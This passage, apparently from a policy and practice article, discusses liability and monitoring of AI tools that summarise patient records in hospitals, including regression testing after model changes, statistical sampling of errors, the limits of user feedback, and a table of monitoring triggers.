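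### A draft law and a voluntary certificate

Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate health committee when the FDA revised its guidance, has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. The draft has no legal force. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it would clarify whether the FDA or ONC oversees a given health care AI tool and create a way for federal programs to pay for AI-based services. Clearer responsibilities would help with tools that both summarise and diagnose.

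In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, and announced plans for a voluntary certification based on it. The two organizations recommend that hospitals have a governance structure, tell patients about AI where appropriate, protect data, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality, and report safety events confidentially. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave each hospital to decide how many errors are acceptable.

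### Who is liable for a wrong summary

There seems to be no published court decision about a clinician who followed a wrong AI summary, so courts would have to apply ordinary negligence law. In a US malpractice case, that generally means asking whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have and, if not, whether the lapse caused the harm.

Suppose a summary gives the 68-year-old man's apixaban dose as 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg, and a doctor renews the prescription at the lower dose. If he then has a stroke, the doctor's decision would be hard to defend because the correct dose was on the medication list. If the summary instead left out the lump in his lung, the doctor may have had no reason to look for it. The patient might then have a better claim against the hospital for choosing a tool that loads only recent notes and not telling staff about that limit. Hospitals are also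 usually liable for the negligence of doctors they employ.

Suing the vendor is harder because contracts and user instructions often leave responsibility with the clinician, as OpenAI's do for its Epic link. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. An EU directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026 treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective tool sold after that date can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent.

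Balonis (2026) argues in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* that a framework from the American Medical Association shifts liability to health systems, which therefore need logs showing who accessed which data. The association is a professional body, so its framework is not law. Balonis is also an executive at Kiteworks, a data security company. The advice about logs is still sound, because a hospital can't tell whether an error came from the record, the loading step or the model unless it can reconstruct the text that the model received.

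### Rerunning fixed test cases

Vendors regularly replace the models behind these tools, and an update that improves average performance can still make some answers worse. Stanford reruns an automation's test cases whenever a company updates or retires the underlying model. Hospitals should also rerun the tests when the prompt or the rules for loading the record change.

When comparing two versions of a model, the cases on which their results differ matter more than the overall scores. Suppose the old model is right on 180 of 200 cases and the new one on 184. The new model may have corrected ten of the old model's errors and made six new ones. A clinician should read those six cases before the switch, because one of them could be a missed cancer.

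A test set of saved text tests only the model, so the tool will still pass even if a software update stops pathology reports from reaching it. Stanford's team therefore periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again and compares the new data with the old. It also adds clinicians' assessments of real outputs to the test sets, which keeps the sets closer to current patients.

### Sampling errors in real use

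Test cases can't cover everything users ask, so hospitals also have to check a sample of real output. Software can do most of the error counting, as it does at Stanford, but clinicians should check some of its findings because many of the errors it flags may be false alarms. Hospitals should also keep the checking model fixed, because replacing it may change the error count even if the summaries haven't changed.

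How large a rise should cause concern depends on the sample size. Suppose a tool averages 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, as ChatEHR did, with a standard deviation of 3, and the hospital checks 100 summaries a month. The monthly average then has a standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3. A limit two standard errors above the usual level would be

2.33 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.93

An unchanged tool would exceed this in only about 2% of months, so a higher figure is worth investigating.

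Detecting rare, serious errors requires much larger samples. If checkers find none in n summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 clean summaries, as many as 3% could contain a serious error. Lowering that limit to 0.5% requires 600 clean summaries.

Automated counts don't catch what a summary leaves out, so each month a clinician should read about twenty whole records and note any omissions. That sample is too small to give a precise omission rate, but it may well show that the tool keeps leaving out the same kind of finding.

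### Why user feedback is not enough

User feedback takes few resources to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only about 5% of ChatEHR users gave any. In Brussels, users gave less feedback after the hospital-wide launch than the pilot group had. The one-month pilot had 28 physicians, 64% of whom used the tool daily, and produced 482 conversations. In the five months after the launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations, about 3,000 a month. Yuksel concludes that routine use reduces voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

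The pilot physicians were probably unusual. They averaged 17 conversations each in a month, compared with about three per user afterwards, and people who join a pilot expect to give feedback. A hospital that plans its monitoring around the amount of feedback from a pilot will probably receive less than it expects.

User feedback can miss most serious errors, as a rough calculation shows. Stanford's 10% sample contained 719 summaries, so clinicians must have generated about 7,200 in those 12 weeks. Suppose one in 200 of these, or 36, had a serious error. If users noticed half of the errors and reported 5% of the ones they noticed, the hospital would receive about one report in that time.

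Ratings are more useful for deciding which tasks to check more closely. Among ChatEHR users who gave feedback, 95.6% of ratings were positive when the task was to identify barriers to discharge, but only 72.6% when it was to summarise a patient's history. This suggests Stanford should sample more of the history summaries. The figures are approximate, because software labelled the tasks and clinicians agreed with its labels only about 74% of the time.

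Clinicians' actions are another source of evidence. Of the patients whom both ChatEHR and clinicians thought might be suitable for hospice care, 20% were referred. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording the outputs that staff reverse, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. A record of both decisions is needed to measure how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

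### Measures and triggers

Each hospital should set its limits from its own pilot. These would suit a summary tool with ChatEHR's error rate:

| Measure | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases, rerun at every change of model, prompt or loading rules | Any newly wrong answer that could change a diagnosis or treatment | Keep the old version until a clinician has reviewed the case |
| Test patients' records, extracted again each week | A type of document is missing | Warn users the same day; suspend affected tasks until it is fixed |
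| Unsupported claims in 100 sampled summaries a month | Average above 2.9 | Investigate; suspend summaries if it happens two months running |
| Omissions in 20 fully reviewed records a month | The same kind of important finding missing twice | Change the prompt or loading rules, then rerun the test cases |
| Reports from users and patients | One report of actual or narrowly avoided serious harm | Review within a day; suspend the task if the error could recur |
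| Number of user reports | Down by half while use is steady | Double the sample of summaries |

The last trigger, a drop in complaints, is easy to overlook because it looks like good news. It may mean that the tool has improved, but in Brussels reports fell as the tool became routine. Before adopting a tool for diagnosis, a hospital should also measure how often the model and the hospital's clinicians miss the same cases, and repeat that measurement when the model changes.
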